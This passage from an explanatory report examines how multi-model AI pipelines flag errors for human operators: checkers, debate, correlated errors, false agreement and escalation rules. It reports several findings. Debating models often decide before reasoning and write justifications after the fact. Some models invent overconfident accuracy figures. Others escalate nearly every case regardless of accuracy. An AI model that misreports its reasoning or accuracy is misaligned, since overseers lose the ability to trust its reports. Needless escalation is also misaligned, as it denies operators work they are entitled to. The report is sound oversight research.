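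The models wrongly rejected recommendations partly because the customer reviews were not labelled by restaurant, so the models could not confirm the claims in the trace. Labelling each review cut the Qwen model's false rejections under the most detailed trace from 96% to 65%. Even with labels, false rejections rose with the detail of the trace, from 25% with no trace to 65% with the most detailed one. The model's confidence did not help identify wrong rejections, averaging 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one.

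This creates a lot of extra work in a pipeline whose output is mostly correct. If 960 of 1,000 invoices are correct, a rise in false rejections from 39% to 60% sends back about 200 more correct invoices, and each one uses a retry or the operator's time. A designer can reduce the problem by giving the checker labelled evidence and a short summary instead of the full trace, and by testing the checker on work known to be correct. Because the evidence was always easy to see, the experiment can't show whether a trace would hide an error when the evidence against that error is hard to find.

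### Checking code and checking prose

Extra checking steps help with some kinds of work more than others. The Ramanujan Challenge, held in July and August 2026, invited people to prove formulas in number theory with AI help. Participants submitted 228 entries containing 4,802 pages of written proofs and more than a million lines of code. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline built to help judge them. The pipeline first runs the code and records whether it works. Agents then summarise the written proof and the code separately and list the problems in each, and another agent compares the summaries.

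The researchers had three models grade 137 submissions as correct, partial or seriously flawed, both with and without the pipeline's output and on a comparable budget. For code, the pipeline raised agreement with human verdicts from 54.2% to 63.3%, though the starting point was low, since a grader that always answered "partial" would also have scored 54.2%. The share of verdicts that wrongly passed code as correct fell from 23.6% to 11.7%. For written proofs, agreement fell from 66.2% to 63.3%. The models wrongly passed fewer proofs (4.9% of verdicts instead of 7.1%), but they marked down 35.8% of the correct proofs, up from 28.4%.

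The difference is probably because software can run code, whereas a model can only read a written proof and form an opinion. Sorani and colleagues did not test the pipeline's steps separately, so this is a guess. The human verdicts are also imperfect, because only one person judged each part of a submission, and those who judged the written proofs had first read AI summaries of them. For an operator, the result on proofs means accepting fewer bad proofs but having to recover more good ones that were wrongly rejected. That is worthwhile only if missing an error is much worse than having to do a review.

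### Debate

A debate starts with separate answers and usually ends with a vote, but it takes more computation than a vote alone because the models revise their answers in between. Three models that revise their answers over three rounds produce twelve answers in total instead of three, and the later prompts are longer because they contain the other models' arguments.

The extra work of debate seems to bring little benefit. In tests by Choi and colleagues, the best form of debate averaged 74% with one model and 70% with the other, compared with 77% and 72% for a plain vote. They also proved that, in a simple mathematical model of debate, an agent's expected belief in the right answer stays the same from round to round. Agents pull one another towards wrong answers as well as right ones, and on average these pulls cancel out. Debate can also make results considerably worse. It lowered accuracy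 from 82.9% to 76.1% in a prediction-market test reported in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026).

For oversight, the greater harm is the loss of disagreement. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) compared debate with a control in which the same three agents reconsidered their answers for the same number of rounds without seeing one another's answers. They used three small models and drew on a set of 2,400 questions. Debate beat the initial vote by about one percentage point with two of the models, and its gain with the third could be due to chance. Unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common with debate than in the control. When a group began with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous, it settled on the original majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases.

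Longer debates made this worse. After twelve rounds, 94% to 99% of the groups that had disagreed at first were unanimous, compared with about 36% in the control. Batra and colleagues also estimated how much independent judgment was left, using the formula 3/(1 + 2ρ), which gives the number of independent voters equivalent to three voters with error correlation ρ. After debating, three debaters were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, so an operator who sees all three agree learns little more than they would from one of them alone.

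The agents also often switched answers before working through the arguments. The researchers stopped agents that were about to switch, right after those agents had read the others' messages, and found that between 49% and 65% already favoured the answer they would later give. The reasoning an agent then wrote often justified a choice it had already made, so an operator shouldn't treat a debate transcript as a record of why the models agreed.

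These were copies of the same small model, and larger or more varied models may hold their positions better. Either way, a pipeline that uses debate should store the models' answers from before the first round and use them to decide when to escalate.

### Reconciling two answers

Debate can also mean a contest in which two models defend fixed, opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares such contests with a cooperative method in which each model answers separately and explains its answer. Each model then reads the other's argument and looks for the crux, the premise or step on which the two answers differ. It then keeps its answer or adopts the other one, and explains why. The exchange stops when the models agree or after five turns, and a judge then gives the final answer.

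The test used 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which two strong models had disagreed and exactly one of them was right. The judges were much weaker models, which averaged 19.6% accuracy on their own. They averaged 62.1% with the cooperative method, compared with 49.2% when the models argued for fixed positions. The cooperative method scored higher in 10 of 12 combinations of judge, question set and model pair. Showing the judge two explanations that the models had written independently gave 57.0%.

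The better model of each pair, working alone, was right on 64.6% of these questions, so always taking its answer would have done slightly better than the whole procedure. Reconciliation beat the better model with GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 (67.6% to 64.9%) but fell well short of it with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 (56.5% to 64.4%). Before adding up to five rounds of discussion, a designer should check whether one model is usually right when the two disagree.

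The method also leaves the operator almost nothing to review. Escalating every disagreement would have sent all 620 questions to a person, while escalating only those the models failed to resolve would have sent about 12. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and a judge from the study adopted the agreed answer nearly every time, even though more than a third of the final answers were wrong. Jiang and colleagues call agreement on a wrong answer an "agreement trap".

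The judges were models, so the study doesn't show how a human operator would have done. With stronger judges, the fixed-position contest beat cooperation by about three percentage points. This suggests that an operator who knows the subject may learn more from two opposing arguments than from an agreed answer.

### Which disputes to leave for the operator

The choice depends largely on whether anything outside the models can show which answer is right. A supplier register can do this for a bank account, arithmetic for an invoice total, and a test for a piece of software. Where such a check exists, the models can settle the dispute, provided the outcome depends on the check and not on whether they agree. A checker that sends work back suits these cases because it can show the worker exactly what failed.

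Where no such check exists, the pipeline should keep each model's first, separate answer and send the disagreement to the operator. If three models voted on whether the firm's €8,000 limit includes tax, the firm would follow a rule that nobody there had chosen.

Tanveer's mid-tier reviewer is a partial exception, since it corrected 12 answers without an outside check. A designer can let models settle such disputes if a trial justifies it. The trial should use past disagreements whose right answers are known, count both the wrong answers the method corrects and the right answers it makes wrong, and compare the result with taking the better model's answer. Even then, the pipeline should record that the models disagreed at first, so that someone can later check how often the settlement was wrong.

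## What disagreement reveals and what agreement hides

A record of the models' initial disagreements shows the operator which cases to check. It doesn't help with cases where the models agreed from the start, which include every false agreement. The number of false agreements depends on how often each model is wrong and how much their errors overlap. A short formula gives the rate of false agreement for two models.

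### The arithmetic of two checkers

Suppose two checkers each accept or reject claims such as "this bank account belongs to the supplier". Consider only the false claims, which both should reject. The first checker wrongly accepts a share p1 of them, and the second a share p2. With an error correlation of r, the share that both accept is

FA = p1·p2 + r·√(p1(1 − p1)·p2(1 − p2))

The formula follows from the definition of correlation. Each checker scores 1 for a false claim it accepts and 0 for one it rejects. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both checkers are wrong, so the average product is FA. Subtracting p1·p2, the overlap that independent errors would produce, gives the covariance of the scores. The correlation r is that covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. A score of 0 or 1 with average p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), so substituting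 and rearranging gives the formula.

When the better checker gets a claim wrong and the other gets it right, their disagreement exposes the error. The share of the better checker's errors exposed this way is therefore 1 − FA/min(p1, p2). The table applies this formula to 1,000 false claims, of which one checker wrongly accepts 10% and the other 5%.

| Error correlation | False claims both accept | Better checker's 50 errors that disagreement exposes |
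|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 5 | 45 (90%) |
| 0.3 | about 25 | about 25 (51%) |
| 0.69 (upper bound) | 50 | 0 |

At the upper bound, the weaker checker accepts every false claim that the better one accepts. The correlation is still only 0.69, because the weaker checker also makes 50 errors of its own. A second checker can therefore expose none of the false claims that the better one accepts, even when the correlation is well below 1.

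The share of errors that disagreement exposes can also fall while the pipeline improves. If the better checker's error rate drops from 5% to 2.5% and the correlation stays at 0.3, the number of false claims that both checkers accept falls from 25 to about 17. But disagreement then exposes only 34% of the better checker's errors, down from 51%.

### How much error two models share

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) measured false agreement among 15 open-weight models from five families, ranging from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. Each model judged whether claims from five datasets were true. The claims included simple factual statements, statements about a passage and descriptions of film reviews.

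The researchers read each model's judgment from its yes-or-no text answer and from a probe, a small classifier trained on labelled examples to predict from the model's internal activity whether a claim was true. Going by their text answers, pairs of models both wrongly accepted 30.2% of false claims, largely because many models said yes too readily. When two checkers each accept more than half of the false claims, they must accept some of the same ones.

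To remove this bias, the researchers adjusted the threshold for the text answers until they accepted as many claims as the probes did. False agreement was then 13.3% for the text answers and 9.1% for the main type of probe. The probes did better because they were more accurate. If errors had been independent, false agreement would have been 9.3% for the text answers and 5.4% for the probes, so correlation added about four percentage points to each. The average error correlation was 0.25 for the text answers and 0.28 for the probes. Disagreement exposed only 39% to 43% of the better probe's errors, depending on the type of probe.

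These rates are shares of false claims, so their effect depends on how many claims in a batch are false. If 40 of 1,000 invoices were wrong and the false agreement rate were 13.3%, both checkers would approve about five of the wrong ones. The models answered in one word without reasoning first, so stronger models that reason will probably have different rates.

### A consistency check that needs no labels

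Measuring false agreement normally requires labelled cases, whose right answers are already known. Gorbett and colleagues devised a check that gives a minimum rate without labels. It pairs each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true, and asks each model about both separately. A model that accepts both that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72 must be wrong about one of them, whichever is true. When two models each accept both claims, they make the same error, and the proportion of pairs on which this happens is the guaranteed minimum rate of false agreement.

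The check misses shared errors when at least one model flips, meaning it accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. Suppose two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of the ten, both also accept the true claim. The check finds those six, so it certifies false agreement of at least 6% when the real rate is 10%. In the other four pairs, at least one model has flipped, so the answers don't prove a shared error. The paper shows that unlabelled answers alone can't determine how many such errors there are, so the check can't show that false agreement is low.

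The check found 71% to 98% of false agreements, depending on the dataset, when the text answers were left at their original thresholds. It found 30% to 78% after the bias towards yes was removed, and 5% to 77% for probes trained on both claims of each pair. Training a model to answer consistently can therefore make its shared errors harder for the check to detect without removing them.

On the three harder datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that both models in a typical pair accepted were false, based on the adjusted text answers. Without labels, the check could certify between 2% and 11%. The claims came in pairs with exactly one false claim in each, so half of all claims were false, a far higher proportion than in most business pipelines.

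An invoice team could run the check on a few hundred real invoices, asking each model separately whether the total exceeds the approved limit and whether it is within the limit. Many shared contradictions would be a good reason to distrust the models' agreement, but finding only a few would be weak evidence that the agreement is reliable. The two claims must be exact opposites, so that exactly one is true of each invoice. "The total is above the order" and "the total is below the order" don't qualify, because both are false when the amounts are equal.

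The researchers also trained a detector to identify which agreed claims were wrong, using labelled claims from the same dataset. Of the tenth of agreed claims it rated most suspicious, between 31% and 48% were false agreements, compared with 5% to 18% of agreed claims chosen at random. Detectors trained on other datasets did much worse, and on one dataset barely beat random choice. A simpler score, based on the less confident probe's uncertainty, needed no further labels. Of the tenth of claims it ranked highest, 23% were false agreements, compared with 10% of claims chosen at random. Both methods need access to a model's internal activity, which companies that sell access to closed models don't normally provide.

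### Why a different developer is not enough

Gorbett and colleagues tested whether choosing models from different developers reduces shared errors, using probes rather than text answers. Pairing models from different families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of probe and from 0.42 to 0.35 with the other. False agreement hardly changed, going from 9.8% to 8.9% with the first type and from 8.4% to 8.9% with the second.

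This follows from the formula. Correlation accounted for only about half of false agreement, so a modest fall in correlation removes about one percentage point at most. False agreement varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%. Choosing the least correlated pair could increase false agreement, because such pairs often contained weaker models. On the dataset of simple facts, the least correlated pair agreed falsely on 4.9% of false claims, compared with 0.6% for the best pair. A designer should therefore test candidate pairs on labelled cases from the actual work and choose the one with the lowest measured false agreement.

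Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied a related question on a much larger scale: how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. This matters when a question has more than two possible answers, because models that choose different wrong answers still disagree, and the disagreement alerts the operator. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on another, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

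Models agreed on wrong answers more often when they came from the same company or shared an underlying design. More accurate models also shared more of their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. The fact that a checker comes from a different company is therefore weak evidence that its errors are independent.

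The same problem affects firms that use one model to grade another. In the study's tests, a grading model overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. A pipeline's error rate will look too low if the model measuring it is similar to the models in the pipeline.

### Panels that agree too much

A designer might try to overcome shared errors by adding more models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families on 1,000 sentence pairs. The models had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was whichever one 100 people chose most often.

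The errors of the nine models had an average correlation of 0.391. Batra and colleagues applied a formula for effective votes to three debaters. For n models with average error correlation r, the formula is n/(1 + (n − 1)r). Here it gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes.

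The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. If the models' errors had been independent, the vote would have been right on about 94%. On two other sets of sentences, the best single model beat the panel, by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%. Keeping only the best model from each family left 1.9 effective votes, and the three most correlated pairs were all between models from different families. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated.

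People disagree on many of the items, so some of the "errors" are matters of judgment. That disagreement doesn't explain the result, because the panel was still worth only about 2.7 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people gave the same answer.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice legal questions, without internet access. A majority vote scored 84.3%, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often chose a different answer. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

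All 15 models missed the same five questions. One of these was ambiguous. Another depended on a government resolution that the models had not received, so adding more models would not have helped.

### When every model is wrong

A vote can't choose an answer that no model has given. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) shows that if all the models are wrong together on a share β of cases, no method of selecting one of their answers, including a vote, can be right more than 1 − β of the time. Chen ran 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 of the problems (5.2%), which limits any selection method to 94.8% accuracy.

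Error rates and pairwise correlations don't determine this ceiling. Suppose models A, B and C each process the same four invoices in two pipelines.

| | First pipeline: models that err | Second pipeline: models that err |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice 1 | A, B and C | none |
| Invoice 2 | A | A and B |
| Invoice 3 | B | A and C |
| Invoice 4 | C | B and C |

In both pipelines, each model is wrong on two invoices and each pair of models is wrong together on one, so the error rates and pairwise correlations are identical. But only the first pipeline has an invoice that every model gets wrong.

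The gap also matters in real data. A standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations on the mathematics problems predicted that all 67 models would fail together on about 2% of the problems, less than half the actual rate. They failed together on only seventeen problems, so the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 3% and 8%. A designer who wants to know the rate has to count joint failures on a set of labelled cases.

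The format of a question also affects how often all the models fail together. Chen gave the models the same 79 science questions, first with answer options and then without. With options, at least one model got each question right, but without them, all the models failed on ten questions (12.7%). Models can guess correctly when they have options, so multiple-choice tests can make a group of models look safer than it would be in work that requires written answers.

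When every model is wrong but their answers differ, the disagreement can still bring the case to the operator's attention. The operator then has to work out the answer independently, because none of the models' answers is right.

### Three models on 1,189 market questions

Kota gives a detailed count of what disagreement exposes and what agreement hides. In a prediction market, people bet on future events, and someone must later decide whether each event happened. Kota had three models make that decision for 1,189 yes-or-no questions from the market operator Kalshi, all of which had closed since May 2025, and treated Kalshi's own rulings as the right answers. For each question, all three models received the same set of up to ten sources from a search engine.

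Two of the models were DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B. The third is listed as GPT-5 nano in the paper's abstract and methods but as GPT-4o in its results tables. All of these models are weaker than current ones, so a similar pipeline should now make fewer errors. But disagreement between the models may not expose a larger share of the remaining errors, because more accurate models tend to have more of their mistakes in common.

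Individually, the models answered 81.2% to 82.4% of the questions correctly. A majority vote reached 82.9% and a confidence-weighted vote reached 83.4%, though the difference between the two votes could be chance. If the models' errors had been independent, the majority vote would have reached about 91%, but the pairwise error correlations were 0.53, 0.58 and 0.69. With errors this correlated, disagreement between two models exposed only 23% to 37% of the better model's errors.

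The majority vote made 203 errors. The three models were unanimous on 978 questions and right on 88.3% of them, which accounts for 114 of the errors. They split on the other 211 questions, where the majority was right 57.8% of the time, which accounts for the remaining 89. The models therefore disagreed on 44% of the questions the vote got wrong. If their errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong together on about seven questions instead of 114.

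Kota also split the questions into two groups at the median of the models' average stated confidence, which was 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Questions | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous, high confidence | 563 | 12 | 2% |
| Unanimous, low confidence | 415 | 102 | 25% |
| Split, high confidence | 46 | 20 | 43% |
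| Split, low confidence | 165 | 69 | 42% |

Confidence made a large difference when the models agreed and almost none when they disagreed. Of the 114 errors hidden by agreement, 102 were in the low-confidence group. The 2% error rate in the high-confidence group may be slightly too low, because Kota set the confidence cutoff using the same questions. The questions also came from only 703 separate markets, so many were closely related.

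Some of the hidden errors came from the evidence the models shared. One question asked whether the S&P 500 share index would rise above a certain level between March 2025 and January 2026. It did, but all ten sources were forecasts from 2023 and 2024. The three models found no report of the rise and answered no. Another question asked whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode in the 51st season of *Saturday Night Live*. None of the sources mentioned Powell as a host, and all three models were wrong again. Replacing one of them with a model from another developer would probably not have helped, because the replacement would have read the same sources.

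### What the debate figures show

In the second part of the experiment, the models debated by reading one another's reasoning once before giving their final answers. The debate lowered accuracy from 82.9% to 76.1%, which Kota attributes to models persuading one another of wrong answers.

The paper's counts don't support that explanation. After reading the others' reasoning, the models changed only 88 of their 3,567 individual answers, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, for a net loss of two correct answers. The final scores imply that each model was already right on only about 75% to 76% of the questions before the debate began. The first-round instructions differed slightly from those in the voting test, which may account for some of the gap. Whatever the cause, the large drop in accuracy is poor evidence against debate.

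The debate removed some useful warnings. The models disagreed at first on 187 questions and later agreed on 58 of them. The agreed answer was right in only 57% of those cases, so about 25 wrong answers became unanimous.

### Weighing disagreement as a warning

Operators can use disagreement without labelled cases or access to the models' internal activity, and a pipeline that already runs several models can detect it with little extra work. Split votes are also much more likely to be wrong than unanimous ones. In Kota's test, 42% of the split votes were wrong, compared with 12% of the unanimous ones. In Kohli's main test, the figures were 37% and 9%. Low confidence was a less precise signal in Kota's data, where 29% of the answers in the low-confidence half were wrong.

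The next table compares how much the three voting tests exposed when any dissent counted as disagreement. The counts follow from the published percentages.

| | Models | Cases with disagreement | Share of the vote's errors among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kota | 3 | 211 of 1,189 (18%) | 89 of 203 (44%) |
| Kohli | 9 | 681 of 1,000 (68%) | 251 of 280 (90%) |
| Manrique and colleagues | 15 | at least 205 of 305 (67%) | at least 43 of 48 (90%) |

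Disagreement within the two larger panels exposed about 90% of their errors, even though neither panel's vote clearly beat its best single model. Extra models can therefore help flag errors even when they don't improve the vote. But these panels disagreed on about two-thirds of the cases, and reviewing two-thirds at random would have exposed about two-thirds of the errors. Disagreement among Kota's three models exposed fewer errors but flagged a much smaller share of cases. The tasks differed, so panel size may not be the only reason.

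Relying on disagreement to find errors may miss the ones that matter most. None of these studies measured what the hidden errors would cost, so they don't show this directly, but the concern is reasonable because a shared mistake often comes from something that affects many cases, such as a missing record or a misread rule. It will then recur until someone notices. If every model takes the firm's €8,000 limit to exclude tax when the firm meant to include it, the pipeline will make the same wrong decision on each affected invoice without flagging any of them.

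The amount of disagreement can also mislead an operator about where the problems are. Kota's models disagreed on 24% of the politics questions, and their majority vote was wrong on 21%. They disagreed on only 20% of the company questions, but the vote was wrong on 42%. An operator who judged difficulty by disagreement would have worried more about politics. With only 50 company questions, the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap in accuracy is large.

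On balance, disagreement is a useful first warning, as long as nobody treats agreement as proof. Kota's results suggest that designers should also use confidence to decide which cases go to the operator. But 12 errors came with both agreement and high confidence, so someone must also audit a sample of the cases that raise no warning.

A designer can also try to make the models' errors less alike by giving them different evidence. For an invoice, one model could read the scan while another starts from the supplier register and the payment history. The second might notice a duplicate bill, which adding more models to read the same scan would not reveal. None of these studies tested this, but it addresses a cause of shared error that remains even when the models come from different developers.

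## Choosing which cases go to the operator

Warnings such as disagreement between models and low confidence help only if a rule uses them to decide which cases to escalate to the operator. Five rules are common, and pipelines often combine them.

| Rule | Example on the scaffolding invoice | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Escalate any split | The two readings of the bank account differ | Errors the models share |
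| Escalate below a confidence threshold | A model scores its reading of the account number at 70% | Confident errors |
| Escalate when an agent asks | An agent asks whether the €8,000 limit includes tax | Errors the agent doesn't suspect |
| Escalate by stakes and reversibility | The payment would go to a new bank account | Small errors repeated on many invoices |
| Pass doubtful cases up through tiers of models | A stronger model rereads the page, and the operator gets only what it can't settle | Errors the first tier accepts |

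A rule based on stakes can expose an error even when all the models are confident and agree, because it depends on what the pipeline is about to do. But most of the cases it escalates are correct. The other rules need some sign of doubt from the models, and they work better in combination, as Kota's figures for agreement and confidence showed.

### Selective prediction and learning to defer

In selective prediction, a model answers a case only if its confidence reaches a threshold, and otherwise abstains. The share of cases it answers is its coverage. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and usually makes the remaining answers more accurate. If a pipeline sends every abstention to the operator, the share of cases the operator must review is one minus the coverage. Selective prediction dates to at least 1957, when C. K. Chow studied character-recognition systems that could decline to classify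 a character.

Unlike selective prediction, learning to defer takes into account how well the operator would do on the case. The system learns from past cases for which it has both the right answer and the operator's answer, and it hands over a case when the operator is at least as likely to be right as the model. Suppose a model is 70% sure of a stained digit. The case should go to the operator if they can look up the account and would be right 99% of the time, but the model should keep it if the operator has only the same stained page and would be right 60% of the time.

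A reviewer's accuracy also changes during the day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The share of healthy scans they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues built a system that tracks such changes and hands over fewer cases when the reviewer is doing badly. They tested it on image labelling, with simulated reviewers whose accuracy rose and fell like that of three real annotators. Accuracy with the three simulated reviewers was 93.7%, 93.7% and 94.8%, compared with 90.4%, 91.5% and 93.9% for a system that assumed constant reviewer accuracy. The gains were similar when they replayed the annotators' real answers, though the smallest could be due to chance.

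Most of the benefit came from knowing how the reviewer's performance usually changes over time. Removing all feedback on the reviewer's recent answers reduced the benefit by at most 0.36 percentage points. A firm could therefore probably get much of the benefit by scheduling difficult cases for the hours when its reviewers do best. Automatic adjustment weakens oversight because the models take over more cases as the reviewer tires, and their errors on those cases go unseen. A system that rarely hands over cases also can't detect when the reviewer has recovered.

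### Calibrating a threshold to a guaranteed agreement rate

A model that reports 90% confidence may be right much less often, so a designer can't simply set the threshold at the accuracy they want. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, calculate the threshold from labelled cases instead. In their tests, a model judges which of two texts is better, and the aim is to agree with most human judges at a chosen rate. The method works as follows:

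1. Choose the agreement rate to guarantee, such as 90%, and an acceptable risk of missing it, such as 10%.
2. Collect a calibration set of cases that people have already judged. The main tests used 500.
3. Have the model judge each case and record its confidence.
4. Start with a high threshold. Among the calibration cases that reach it, count how often the model disagreed with people, then calculate an upper bound on the true disagreement rate. The bound is the highest true rate that would still produce so few disagreements at least 10% of the time.
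5. If the bound is 10% or less, lower the threshold slightly and repeat. Stop at the first failure and keep the last threshold that passed.

Suppose 200 calibration cases reach a threshold and the model disagreed with people on 12 of them. The observed rate is 6% and the bound is about 8.8%, so the threshold passes. At a lower threshold, 300 cases qualify and the model disagreed with people on 24. This threshold fails because the bound is about 10.4%, even though the observed rate of 8% looks acceptable. The margin between the observed rate and the bound allows for luck in the choice of calibration cases.

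The margin made a large difference. Jung and colleagues repeated the procedure on 1,000 random splits of a set of summaries, with a 90% target. Their full method met the target in 90.8% of runs and answered 55.7% of cases. Using GPT-4 with a threshold based on the observed rate alone, they answered a similar share of cases but met the target in only 47.5% of runs. When they set the threshold at 90% stated confidence, they answered 89.6% of cases and met the target in 42.0% of runs.

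The full method improves the confidence score as well. It prompts the model five times, each time with examples of a different annotator's choices, and averages the results. Confidence is low when these simulated annotators disagree. On one benchmark, this cut the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its accuracy from 21.7 to 9.5 percentage points. The method also arranges the models in a cascade, where a cheap model judges first and a stronger one takes over only if the cheap model's confidence falls below the threshold calibrated for that model. The models are now old, but the procedure works with any model whose confidence tends to be higher when it is right.

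The guarantee holds on average across the cases the models answer, not for each type of case, and it assumes that new cases resemble the calibration set. It also doesn't limit the number of unreviewed errors. At 55.7% coverage and 90% agreement, the models would answer 557 of every 1,000 cases and could make about 56 unreviewed errors. The operator would receive the other 443 cases, which are probably harder for people too. On chat responses, human judges agreed with one another 90.2% of the time on cases the models answered, but only 81.5% of the time on cases the models left unanswered.

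An invoice desk would need a stricter target, since its models may already be right on 96% of invoices. Stricter targets require more labelled cases. To guarantee 99% agreement at the same 10% risk, the firm would need at least 230 calibration cases above the threshold, with no disagreements.

### A cost rule for escalation

An agreement target treats all errors alike. A cost rule compares a review's likely savings with its cost. Let e be the chance that the output is wrong, c the reviewer's catch rate, f the false correction rate, L the cost of an error and R the cost of a review.

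Without a review, the expected loss is eL. With one, an existing error survives with probability e(1 − c), and the reviewer introduces a new one with probability (1 − e)f. The expected cost is then [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f]L + R. This is less than eL when

[ec − (1 − e)f] × L > R

Suppose an output has a 4% chance of being wrong, an error costs $500, the reviewer catches 60% of errors and a review costs $8. If the reviewer never spoils a correct output, the expected benefit of a review is 0.04 × 0.60 × $500 = $12, which exceeds the $8 cost, so the pipeline should escalate. If the reviewer spoils 2% of correct outputs, the new errors cost an average of 0.96 × 0.02 × $500 = $9.60. The benefit falls to $2.40, and the pipeline should not escalate. A false correction rate of just over 0.8% is enough to reverse the decision.

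Rearranging the formula gives the chance of error above which a review pays for itself:

e > (R/L + f)/(c + f)

| Reviewer | Escalate if the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|
| Catches every error, spoils nothing | 1.6% |
| Catches 60%, spoils nothing | 2.7% |
| Catches 60%, spoils 2% of correct outputs | 5.8% |

These thresholds are for a $500 error and an $8 review. A designer who assumes a perfect reviewer will escalate many cases where review costs more than it saves. If reviews are free, the rule reduces to the one used in learning to defer, which escalates a case only if the person makes the answer more likely to be right.

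The rule also shows that high stakes alone don't justify review. As an error becomes more expensive, the cost of the review matters less, but the reviewer's own mistakes become more expensive too. If the reviewer catches 60% of errors and wrongly changes 2% of correct outputs, review makes things worse whenever the chance of error is below about 3.2%, whether the error would cost $500 or $5 million. For high-stakes cases with reliable models, the firm first needs a review process that rarely spoils correct work, such as one that requires a second person to confirm any change.

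L depends on how easily an error can be reversed. The only loss from overpaying a regular supplier might be the time needed to reclaim the money, while money sent to a fraudster may be gone for good. The loss from a reviewer's mistake also depends on how easily it can be reversed. If wrongly holding a correct invoice costs $20 rather than $500, the designer should use $20 for false corrections, and the benefit in the example becomes about $11.62 again.

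The cost of a review also depends on how many cases are waiting. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) adds the expected cost of congestion to the price of each review, so the threshold changes with the backlog. Suppose each case ahead in the queue adds 10 cents in delay costs. With 50 cases waiting, the $8 review effectively costs $13, more than the $12 benefit in the first example. The method also counts the delay a new case causes for later ones. It assumes that reviewers are always right, so a designer would have to add the catch rate and the false correction rate.

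Estimating e is difficult because the pipeline learns the right answer only for cases it escalates. If a few lucky results make a model look more reliable than it is, the pipeline stops escalating its answers and never gets the evidence to correct the estimate. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a cautiously low estimate of the model's accuracy, which rises as reviews accumulate. New kinds of case therefore go to the operator more often at first.

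### Letting the model decide when to ask

Another approach is to have the model decide whether to go ahead or ask a person. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested this with eight models on tasks based on recorded human decisions, such as approving loans and judging whether online comments were toxic. Each model read how accurate a simple statistical rule was on similar cases, made a prediction, and then chose whether to act on that prediction or escalate to a person.

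The researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. This implicit threshold ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, which would escalate most cases even at perfect accuracy. Neither a model's size nor its developer reliably predicted its threshold. GPT-5-nano's was 91%, 38 percentage points above that of the larger GPT-5-mini. Replacing one model with another could therefore greatly change the operator's review load, even if both were equally accurate.

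Models also misjudged their own accuracy. Without the accuracy figure, they were overconfident in 66% of the tested combinations of model and condition. On average, GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80%, close to the actual 78%, but its estimates were up to 38 percentage points too low on some kinds of loan application and up to 27 points too high on some kinds of comment.

The researchers then told the models that a wrong action was four times as bad as an escalation. With a perfect reviewer, a model should escalate whenever its accuracy is below 75%. The table shows how often two of the models made the right choice.

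| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Told the costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Further training on worked examples of the cost calculation worked even better. Qwen3.5-9B then made the right choice almost every time, including on a task absent from the training. But when the prompt left out the accuracy figure, the model made one up, usually too high, and at the four-to-one cost ratio it was right only 48% to 68% of the time. The accuracy figure is harder to get right than the arithmetic, so a designer should measure accuracy on past cases and let ordinary software apply the cost rule. An agent's own request for help is still a useful additional trigger, especially when its instructions are ambiguous.

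### Escalating through tiers of models

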